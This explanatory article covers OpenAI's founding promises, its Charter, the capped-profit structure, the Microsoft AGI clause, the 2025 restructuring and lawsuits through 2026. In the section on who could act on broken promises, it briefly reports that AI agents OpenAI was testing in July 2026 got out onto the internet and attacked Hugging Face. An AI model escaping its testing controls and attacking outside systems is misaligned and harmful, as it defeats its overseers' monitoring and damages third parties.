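# OpenAI's founding commitments and what became of them under commercial pressure

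## What did OpenAI promise, and which promises had legal force?

OpenAI is the American artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of engineers and investors founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Today it has two parts. The OpenAI Foundation ("the nonprofit") is the original charity, OpenAI, Inc., under a new name. OpenAI Group PBC ("the company") is a business with shareholders, and the nonprofit appoints its directors. When this structure took effect on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit held 26% of the company's shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

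Between those two dates, OpenAI made promises that few businesses make. It said it would work for humanity rather than shareholders, cap what investors could earn, keep the most advanced AI under the nonprofit's control, and stop competing with a trustworthy rival that came close to building such AI first. It made these promises variously in a document filed with the state of Delaware, in contracts with investors, and in a statement on its website. Where a promise appeared determined who could act if OpenAI broke it.

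### The announcement and the certificate of 2015

The founders filed OpenAI's incorporation papers three days before announcing it on 11 December 2015. The announcement came from Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments firm Stripe, and the machine-learning researcher Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI's stated goal was to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). As a nonprofit, it aimed "to build value for everyone rather than shareholders". Altman, Musk, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services and others had committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years.

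The founders kept more discretion over openness. Their announcement said that OpenAI would share its patents, "if any", with the world, but that researchers would only be "strongly encouraged" to publish their papers, blog posts or code. It did not oblige OpenAI to release any particular model or result.

OpenAI has since changed even this text. On launch day, the founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reposted that wording the same day for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) printed the same words a day later. On OpenAI's website the sentence now ends "as possible", still under the original date. The change may only tidy an awkward phrase, but OpenAI needed nobody's consent to make it.

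A certificate of incorporation legally creates a corporation, and the directors have no authority to act against it. OpenAI's certificate, dated 8 December 2015, is attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), with which the nonprofit registered as a charity in California. Under the certificate's third article, the corporation existed exclusively for charitable or educational purposes, and specifically to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. That technology would benefit the public, and the corporation would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The corporation was "not organized for the private gain of any person".

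The fifth article "irrevocably dedicated" everything the nonprofit owned to those purposes and barred any of its income or assets from benefiting a director, an officer or any other private person. If the nonprofit dissolved, whatever remained after its debts would go to another charity or to a government. The article did not prohibit salaries (the bylaws let the board approve executive pay that it found "just and reasonable") or stop the nonprofit from owning a business that made a profit.

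The original certificate did not contain the terms "artificial general intelligence" or "safety". It had no rule on investors' returns, because the nonprofit had no stock or investors, and no rule on who should control a business the nonprofit might later own. OpenAI added what it now calls its mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, in a later amendment.

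Very few people could amend it. The bylaws of January 2016 gave the vote on amendments to the nonprofit's members and made its directors the only members, so donors, employees and outside bodies had no vote. The registration form of August 2017 lists three directors: Christopher Clark, Altman and Musk.

OpenAI also made statements to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, which recognised it as a tax-exempt charity in November 2016. In its filings that year, according to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI called regular sharing of its research "central to the mission" and promised to release software under open-source licences. It also told the IRS that it intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed. These statements are compatible, since an owner can license software freely,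 but keeping ownership meant that the charity would hold any intellectual property that became valuable.

### The Charter of 2018

In April 2018 OpenAI published the Charter, a short statement of principles that it said it had refined over two years. The Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and states OpenAI's mission in the form it still has. OpenAI would try to build safe and beneficial AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. The Charter groups its principles under four headings.

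The first is "broadly distributed benefits". OpenAI committed to use any influence it gained over the deployment of AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It declared that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. It also said it expected to need substantial resources, and promised to act diligently to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. OpenAI therefore foresaw financial pressure a year before it took any investors, and at this point it responded with a promise.

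The most unusual promises appear under the heading "Long-term safety." OpenAI promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to push other developers to adopt it. It also wrote that it was concerned the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for precautions. It therefore made the stop-and-assist commitment, promising to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI and to help it instead.

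Under "technical leadership", the Charter argued that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. This is in tension with the Charter's concern about a race, since a laboratory that must stay at the cutting edge to have influence adds to the competition. Staying there had also become expensive. The Charter has no rule for when leading and being careful call for different decisions.

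The last heading, "cooperative orientation", covers work with other research and policy institutions and the provision of public goods. OpenAI also used it to take back part of what it had offered in 2015. It wrote that it was still publishing most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". This notice complicates later accusations that OpenAI abandoned openness.

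The Charter names no one who may enforce it and has no procedure for amendment.

### Charities, attorneys general and public benefit corporations

The directors of an ordinary corporation answer to shareholders, who can vote them out, sell their shares or sue. A charity has no owners, but its directors still owe a fiduciary duty, which is a duty to act with care and loyalty for someone else's benefit. They must advance the purpose in the charity's certificate and guard the assets dedicated to it. The Charter's sentence about a fiduciary duty to humanity therefore comes close to restating the law when applied to the nonprofit's directors, though it would be a much bolder claim about the directors of a business with investors.

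Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorney general supervises the board on their behalf. California's attorney general also has authority because charities that hold assets or do business in the state must register there. This is why Kathy Jennings in Delaware and Rob Bonta in California played such a large part in OpenAI's later history.

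Donors and members of the public can seldom sue on a charity's behalf. Courts generally hold that someone who gives money without conditions gives up any say over its use, and a member of the public has suffered no injury beyond what everyone else has suffered. Judges also fear that charities would spend their funds on lawyers if anybody with a grievance could sue. Exceptions include a charity's own directors and donors who attached enforceable conditions to a gift. Musk, who gave money in the early years, got his case to trial, but a jury rejected it (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). In practice, everyone else has to persuade an attorney general to act, and the attorney general is free to decline.

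OpenAI's business took the form of a public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2025. Unlike a charity, a PBC has shareholders, can pay them dividends, and holds assets that are not dedicated to the public. Unlike a conventional corporation, it must name a public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Delaware law requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the business materially affects, and the stated benefit. OpenAI says that a PBC must advance its mission and consider all stakeholders. This description is fair but incomplete, because directors can give more weight to returns without breaking the law if they act in good faith. Only shareholders with a sizeable holding can sue over the balance, so the people the benefit is supposed to reach have no right to do so.

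These default rules worried Not For Private Gain (2025), a campaign coalition that wrote to both attorneys general in May 2025. OpenAI had by then published few details of its plan for a PBC, so the coalition assessed the plan under Delaware's default rules and assumed no stricter obligations than OpenAI had publicly accepted. In October 2025 OpenAI accepted a duty stricter than the default. Its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) records a clause in the company's certificate under which directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues.

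### Who could act on a broken promise

The certificate of incorporation binds OpenAI most tightly. If the nonprofit's directors used its assets for private gain or abandoned its purpose, either attorney general could go to court, and a judge could block a transaction, order the return of assets or remove directors. A blocked transaction would seriously harm a business that needs to raise very large sums. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, which it said it decided after hearing from civic leaders and holding discussions with both attorneys general. When the final deal closed, California Attorney General Bonta's office announced concessions to ensure that "charitable assets are used for their intended purpose" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

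Though legally binding, the promise to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" leaves almost everything to the directors, so an attorney general would struggle to prove a breach. The rules on private gain and property are much firmer.

Nonprofit control is the difficult case, because the founders wrote nothing about it in 2015. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* argued that control was so important to the mission that giving it up would violate the directors' duty to the nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta in May 2025 that the founders chose a public charity because they believed it to be "the most effective vehicle" for the mission, and that OpenAI had since changed its structure as it faced competition from for-profit companies. On this reading, the directors may change the structure when another would serve the mission better. The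 2015 text fits that reading, since it fixes a purpose but not a structure. But Not For Private Gain has a good reply in the fifth article. Control over a business that might build AGI is itself an asset, possibly the most valuable one the nonprofit had, and the directors could not simply hand it to private persons.

From 2019 OpenAI had a for-profit subsidiary, whose terms with investors capped their profits and reserved AGI for the nonprofit. These terms were legally enforceable, but only by the parties to them. An investor who received less than the terms allowed could sue for the difference, and the nonprofit could insist on its share of anything above the cap. Members of the public could do neither. The parties could also agree to change the terms, and the investors stood to gain from a change. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that the caps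 ended in October 2025. The only outside check on such an agreement is again charity law, under which an attorney general can ask whether the nonprofit's directors gave up something valuable for too little.

The IRS oversees the statements that charities make to it. It can revoke a charity's tax exemption if the charity serves private interests, which would be costly. But it does not enforce a laboratory's publishing plans, and a charity can reword its mission in each annual filing. OpenAI has done so and dropped the word "safely", according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*.

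The announcement and the Charter had the least legal force, and the stop-and-assist commitment appeared nowhere else. When OpenAI published them, nobody could have sued to enforce them, and OpenAI could revise either at will. If it broke them, it would lose trust among staff, recruits, officials and the public. That loss matters to a laboratory that competes for a small number of researchers, but it is hard to measure, and OpenAI could decide to accept it.

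Two later events gave OpenAI's published statements somewhat more weight. In October 2025 Delaware's attorney general made it a condition of her consent that the company use the Charter's principles in carrying out the mission, which gave the Charter a possible enforcer where it had had none. The second event was a lawsuit that followed an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November against both the nonprofit and the company, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public when it described its safeguards and monitoring as adequate. He relies on the state's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, neither of which requires him to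 invoke charity law.

*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, restitution, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. The penalty is trivial for a company worth about $500 billion in October 2025, unless a court counts a very large number of violations, but the orders and the loss of profits could hurt. In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. Even if Bonta wins, his legal theory has limits, because a court can test whether monitoring was in place when OpenAI said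 it was but would find it much harder to call a pledge about some future AGI project deceptive.

### Main events, 2015 to 2026

- 8 December 2015: The founders incorporate OpenAI, Inc. in Delaware as a nonprofit.
- 11 December 2015: OpenAI announces itself to the public.
- April 2018: OpenAI publishes the Charter.
- 2019: OpenAI creates a for-profit subsidiary with capped returns for investors.
- November 2023: The nonprofit's board dismisses Altman as chief executive and reinstates him within days.
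- August 2024: Musk sues OpenAI and Altman in federal court.
- 9 October 2024: Delaware's attorney general opens a review of OpenAI's plans to restructure.
- December 2024: OpenAI proposes a restructuring that would end the nonprofit's control of the business.
- 5 May 2025: OpenAI announces that the nonprofit will keep control.
- 27 October 2025: OpenAI and California's attorney general conclude a memorandum of understanding.
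- 28 October 2025: Delaware's attorney general announces a Statement of No Objection, and OpenAI completes the restructuring.
- May 2026: A jury rejects Musk's lawsuit.
- June 2026: OpenAI files confidentially for a stock-market listing, as Grinstein (2026), in *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*, reported.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses the attack on Hugging Face.
- 9 September 2026: The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joins the nonprofit's board, according to the campaign site *OpenAI Report Card*.
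- September 2026: Altman puts the listing off to 2027, as Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reported.
- 16 November 2026: California's attorney general sues the nonprofit and the company.

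## How did the 2019 structure limit profits and reserve AGI for the nonprofit?

By early 2019 OpenAI had decided that donations would not cover the computing power and staff it wanted. On 11 March it announced OpenAI LP, a business that could take investors' money and now employed most of its staff. OpenAI (2019) wrote that it would need to invest billions of dollars and that no existing legal structure let it raise that much while serving the mission, so it devised what it called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to an agreed limit, and the nonprofit would own everything beyond it. When Microsoft invested four months later, OpenAI also excluded AGI from the technology Microsoft could use.

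### Control of the new business

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, a legal form in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners contribute money or work for a share of the profits but have little say in management. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners. The first investors included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman.

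Hoffman also sat on the nonprofit's board, as did Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who worked for the business. To limit conflicts of interest, OpenAI allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake in the partnership. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the mission and the investors' interests might conflict, including any decision to pay out profits.

Investors and employees were warned in large purple boxes at the start of their paperwork, and they signed agreements that the partnership's obligation to the Charter came first, even if that cost them some or all of their stake. The operating agreement of OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company of later years, advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because it might be hard to know what role money would play once AGI existed. These terms protected the directors by leaving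 investors little to sue over if they earned nothing because the board had delayed a product for safety reasons, but they did not require the board to delay anything.

Microsoft's $1 billion investment in July 2019 weakened the nonprofit's position. GeekWire, a technology news site that went through more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit, found that "major decisions" required the approval of limited partners who had contributed a majority of the capital, and that Microsoft had contributed 85% of it. Such decisions included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution. The nonprofit still ran the business, but could no longer reorganise the company without Microsoft's consent.

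That veto was also hard to reconcile with the Charter. In March OpenAI had written that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if its investors received less or nothing, but from July its largest investor could refuse such a merger.

### The cap in numbers

OpenAI capped each investor's return at a multiple of the money they put in, and set that multiple at 100 for the first round. An investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap after earning $1 billion, as TechCrunch calculated when OpenAI announced the structure. If that stake earned $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $4 billion. If it earned $200 million, the investor would keep all of it.

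OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples as it made progress and investors' risk fell. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round and that later investors would have different caps. OpenAI negotiated each cap separately, according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post that collects the public evidence. Altman said in 2021 that the multiple was in "single digits now".

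Microsoft's figures support his account. The company invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which Musk's lawyers produced at trial, put the total return Microsoft could expect on this $13 billion at $92 billion, an average of about seven times the investment. OpenAI has not published the other investors' caps.

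The order of payment mattered as much as the multiples, because those paid last would receive money only if any was left. Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model* describes the order after Microsoft's later investments, with the earliest investors and employees paid first, then Microsoft, and the nonprofit receiving what remained. Microsoft was to receive 75% of profits until it had recovered its investment and 49% after that, according to M.G. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass. On those terms, after paying the earliest investors and employees, OpenAI would have had to distribute about $179 billion before Microsoft received $92 billion. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was a little over $20 billion.

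*Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports figures from David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk. Under the 2023 agreement, OpenAI had to make $275 billion to pay everyone the agreed amounts in full. That total included $6.08 billion for the nonprofit, in return for intellectual property valued at $60.8 million. The nonprofit had the same 100-fold multiple as the first investors, but on a very small base, and its share of the $275 billion was 2.2%. Schizer said this "just raises questions". As Musk's witness, he had reason to stress the small number, and the nonprofit's larger claim was always to the profits beyond $275 billion.

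The 100-fold cap on returns attracted most of the attention in 2019 but applied to little of this money. If Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of the partners' capital, the other partners had put in less than $200 million, so their combined returns could be at most about $18 billion.

### Caps that rose by 20% a year

In 2023 The Economist reported that OpenAI had changed its rules so that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not announced the change, and the report was hard to check for three years, until evidence at the trial confirmed it, at least for Microsoft. GeekWire reported from the hearing that a footnote in the January 2023 memo showed a 20% annual increase beginning in 2025, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed the memo's figures on the witness stand. Luciano-Adams adds that the target also rose with inflation. Schizer described the 20% increases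 as applying to investors generally, and said they would reduce the profits otherwise due to the nonprofit.

An amount that grows by 20% a year doubles in about 3.8 years and is 38 times as large after 20 years. The table applies that rate to the known figures, leaving out inflation and assuming the company pays nothing in the meantime.

| Annual increases | Growth | $10 million invested at 100 times | Microsoft's target | All targets together |
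|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $1 billion | $92 billion | $275 billion |
| 4 | 2.1 | $2.1 billion | $191 billion | $570 billion |
| 10 | 6.2 | $6.2 billion | $570 billion | $1.7 trillion |
| 20 | 38.3 | $38 billion | $3.5 trillion | $10.5 trillion |

Some increase can be justified commercially, because money that arrives in 2040 is worth less to an investor than the same sum in 2026, and a fixed cap ignores the wait. But 20% a year is far more than most investments earn over long periods. Whenever the company's value grew more slowly than that, the investors' claims would become a larger share of it, leaving a smaller share for the nonprofit. The change meant that the cap limited only fast profits, so if AGI produced its great wealth over decades, investors could have taken nearly all of it without reaching their caps.

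### Whether the cap would have mattered

In a July 2019 email, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to earn its money mainly from selling cloud computing to OpenAI, and the cap did not limit that revenue. Her forecast has held up well, as OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

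Hood was right that the cap would do nothing if OpenAI became merely a very successful company. OpenAI had designed it for much larger profits, because it expected in 2019 that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. If one business came to do most of the economy's work, its owners could collect a large part of the world's income, and the cap settled in advance that a charity would be the main owner. The cap never produced a payment, but this is no argument against it, because, like an insurance policy, it was meant for an extreme case.

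By 2026 the extreme case no longer looked remote to investors, who valued the company at $852 billion, according to Fortune (2026). If someone had bought it for that price under the 2023 terms, $275 billion would have met every target, leaving $577 billion for the nonprofit. Two annual increases would have raised the targets to $396 billion and cut the remainder to $456 billion. These figures are rough because they leave out inflation and the claims of anyone who invested after 2023, and because a valuation is only a forecast of future profits.

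The same numbers show how much the 20% rule had already cost the nonprofit. If the company's value grew by 10% a year from $852 billion while the targets grew by 20% a year from $396 billion, the targets would overtake the value in about nine years. After that, the nonprofit would collect nothing beyond its own small target. So the cap mattered a great deal if OpenAI sold itself or paid out enormous profits soon, but much less if the payments came late.

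### The end of the cap

OpenAI proposed replacing the capped-profit structure in December 2024, but its announcement did not mention the caps. Altman addressed them in a letter to employees on 5 May 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). He wrote that the structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world with many AGI companies, and that OpenAI would move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". He also wrote that serving all of humanity currently required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions. On 28 October 2025, Bret Taylor (2025), chair of the nonprofit's board, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI had completed its recapitalization, which ended the caps. In place of its claim to profits above the caps, the nonprofit received ordinary shares and a warrant, a right to more shares later.

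Altman's reason is partly sound. A single laboratory with AGI could charge almost anything, while several competing ones would push prices down, and perhaps none would earn the profits that the cap was meant to limit. But if competition made such profits unlikely, keeping the cap would have cost investors little. Removing it was worth most to investors who thought OpenAI might earn enough to exceed it.

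OpenAI could reasonably reply that investors in risky companies expect most of their bets to fail and depend on a few huge successes, so a limit on the largest gains can put them off even when they consider those gains improbable. They have even less reason to accept a cap if they can buy uncapped shares in a competitor. This explains why OpenAI found the cap hard to keep, but it does not show that the cap had lost its purpose, because the improbable gains that attract investors are the ones OpenAI had promised to the public.

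### AGI and Microsoft's licence

Besides capping profits, OpenAI intended the nonprofit to decide what happened to AGI itself, and it tried to secure this through its contract with Microsoft.

In July 2019 OpenAI said it would rather license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" than build a product, because building one would change its focus. Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. Brockman told Fortune that OpenAI could license any given technology but did not have to, and that it would refuse if a licence went against its mission. OpenAI's 36-page contract with Microsoft became public at Musk's trial. It defined AGI almost exactly as the Charter does, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), which is copied from The Verge.

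OpenAI later explained on its website how the reservation worked, in a passage quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft should it be attained*. The nonprofit's board would determine when OpenAI had attained AGI, and such a system would then fall outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms. The nonprofit could sell access to it, share it in another way, or keep it off the market if that served humanity best.

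The board had to judge whether OpenAI had reached AGI, but neither the contract's definition nor the Charter's included a test. Nobody had settled which kinds of work counted or how much better than people a system had to be. The board also had a stake in the decision, because declaring AGI would free OpenAI from its largest partner, but holding off would keep that partner's money coming. Siegler, who notes that the board was to consult Microsoft, calls this a huge conflict of interest.

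The 2023 agreement apparently narrowed the board's discretion. The Information reported in December 2024 that, according to documents OpenAI had given to investors, the company would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft (collected in Simon Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Those profits came to about $100 billion.

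This definition tied the nonprofit's claim on AGI to the profit caps, which favored the investors. The nonprofit could claim AGI for humanity only once OpenAI had systems capable of generating enough profit to pay those investors the maximum their caps allowed. A system that surpassed scientists and engineers at their work would not have qualified on that ground alone. The board could still argue that the systems qualified before OpenAI had earned the profits, because the test was whether they could generate them.

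Accounts differ on whether the exclusion survived 2023. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said at trial that the updated partnership had already extended Microsoft's access to AGI. But in October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft presented access to AGI models as new. Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati also reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030 and that the only risk was that the board would cut it off. It seems most likely that Microsoft's rights grew in 2023 but that a declaration of AGI could still have ended its access to later models.

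### The agreements of October 2025 and April 2026

Microsoft could veto changes to OpenAI's structure, so OpenAI could not complete the restructuring without a new agreement. The two companies signed one and announced it on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI (2025), it could still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration.

The panel ended the board's sole power to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and the other terms made that decision matter much less. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and now included models created after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", so declaring AGI would no longer prevent Microsoft from using it. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. A verified declaration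 would also still end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue.

An outside panel is in some ways a better judge than a board with money at stake. But the announcement did not name the panel's members, and Transformer pointed out that it was unclear how the panel would work or what definition it would apply. In February 2026 the two companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed.

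Two months later they removed most of what remained of the AGI clause. Under an amendment that Microsoft announced on 27 April 2026, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total that The Information put at $38 billion. Willison concluded from that phrase that the AGI clause was dead, and The Verge reached the same conclusion. The panel may still have a role in Microsoft's rights to research methods, which the announcement does not mention. If the October term remains in force, a finding of AGI could still end those rights before 2030.

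OpenAI had described the clause as a safeguard for humanity. Its board never invoked it, but the clause gave OpenAI leverage because Microsoft could not be sure of keeping access to the technology on which it was building its products. OpenAI gave up that leverage in the same agreement in which Microsoft consented to the restructuring, which helped secure the change in the company's ownership.

### What the nonprofit can still decide about AGI

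The nonprofit still has some power over AGI, and none of it depends on anyone declaring that AGI exists. It appoints the company's directors and can replace them. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of any model, including an AGI, and the mission-only rule in the company's certificate applies to the directors' decisions on safety and security. The committee's power is in one respect more useful than the old clause, because the committee can act on a dangerous model without first settling whether it meets a disputed definition of AGI.

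These powers are narrower than the general authority over AGI that OpenAI once reserved for the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) found that the nonprofit has no right to govern AGI beyond its safety and security approvals and its power over the company's directors. The campaign called this "a poignant loss", but conceded that nonprofit governance of AGI might be hard to reconcile with a stock-market listing.

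Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit could have withheld an AGI from commercial use solely because it would make a few owners extremely rich or powerful, even if it was safe to release. Now the nonprofit would have to show that the release was a safety or security matter, or else rely on directors who must balance the mission against shareholders' interests. Even if it persuaded them to keep the AGI off the market, Microsoft would hold a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032.

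## Why did OpenAI try to end nonprofit control, and why did it retreat?

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which the nonprofit would stop running the business and would own shares in it instead. On 5 May 2025 it decided to keep the nonprofit in control, but it kept most of the rest of the plan. OpenAI needed more money than its 2019 structure could easily attract, but this better explains why it wanted ordinary shares than why it wanted to end nonprofit control. The best explanation for the retreat is that two attorneys general could have gone to court to stop the plan.

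### The founders' talks of 2017

OpenAI's leaders wanted a for-profit business years before they had anything to sell. According to *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024), OpenAI raised $137 million in cash as a charity, less than a third of it from Musk, and Microsoft and Google each gave it at least $50 million in cloud-computing credits and discounts. By early 2017 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars. That summer they and Musk agreed that a for-profit was the next step, according to *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024).

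The founders could not agree on who would control the company. They considered giving Musk a majority interest and four seats on a 12-member board, with one seat each for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Musk told jurors in 2026 that he had intended his majority to shrink quickly. OpenAI, however, wrote in *The truth Elon left out* that Musk had said he needed full control because he had once had a bad experience without it, and that he deserved most of the equity, in part because he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars.

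ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reported that Sutskever and another co-founder warned Musk by email that he could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They rejected his terms in September 2017, the same month he created a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that the talks ended in 2018 in a "weird halfway breakup". According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, she said the other three accepted the nonprofit but were still interested in a company that could attract investors. Musk left the board in February 2018.

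OpenAI published much of this history to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit, and it chose material that suits that purpose. Even so, the emails and testimony support its main claim, that the founders objected to one man controlling AGI, not to investors as such. In public, Altman defended the nonprofit on other grounds. "We don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders," he said in 2017, which Not For Private Gain later quoted against him.

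### The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

The capped-profit company of 2019 met OpenAI's need for investors for a few years and left the nonprofit's board in charge. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman as directors. Sutskever, one of the directors behind the decision, testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Another former director testified that Altman had fostered a "toxic culture of lying", as DW reported from the trial. Altman told the court that he believed he was honest and trustworthy.

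The directors could dismiss Altman without anyone's consent, but they could not run a laboratory without its staff, almost all of whom sided with him. Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and colleagues who wanted to follow them, so employees could leave without giving up their work. Altman returned after five days.

People still disagree about why the employees supported him. The coalition that petitioned California's attorney general in April 2025 pointed to their financial stakes. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) called this an "outrageous claim" with "zero support". The employees did have a financial motive, because the dismissal had put at risk a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. But they may also have thought that supporting him was right, and nobody has shown which mattered more.

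Investors learned that directors who owed them nothing could remove the chief executive overnight. In 2024, Microsoft and others demanded changes, according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024). The consumer group Public Citizen concluded instead that the nonprofit no longer controlled anything, writing in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had clearly functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023. Both had a point, since the nonprofit had great legal power but had just failed to make the chief executive's removal last.

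In the following months OpenAI added five independent directors, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline. Microsoft received a nonvoting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024. A friendlier board could reassure investors only while its members stayed, but a new legal structure would also protect investors from later boards.

### Money that depended on a restructuring

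In 2024 OpenAI expected revenue of $3.7 billion and a loss of about $5 billion, according to CSET's *OpenAI Raises $6.6 Billion But Departures Point to Difficult Transition*. On 2 October it announced raising $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reported that investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not complete its shift to a for-profit structure within two years. ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* described a narrower right, under which some investors could renegotiate or withdraw if OpenAI had not made "specific restructuring changes". It is unclear from either report whether the required changes included ending nonprofit control. Either way, a company losing $5 billion a year would have struggled to repay the money.

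The next round was larger and had a closer deadline. On 31 March 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion, some of it from partners, at a valuation of $260 billion before the new money. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), OpenAI would receive $10 billion in April and up to $30 billion in December. The December payment would fall to $10 billion unless OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of 2025 or, in certain circumstances, early 2026.

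Under OpenAI's capped-profit structure, the nonprofit was last in line for profits. SoftBank wanted OpenAI to replace this arrangement with shares, and OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion if it did not. SoftBank's published condition does not mention who would appoint the directors.

### OpenAI's case and the plan of December 2024

OpenAI argued that it could no longer raise enough money under its existing structure to stay at the forefront of AI. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By the end of 2024, it wrote, major companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI. It said investors wanted to support OpenAI but, at that scale, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

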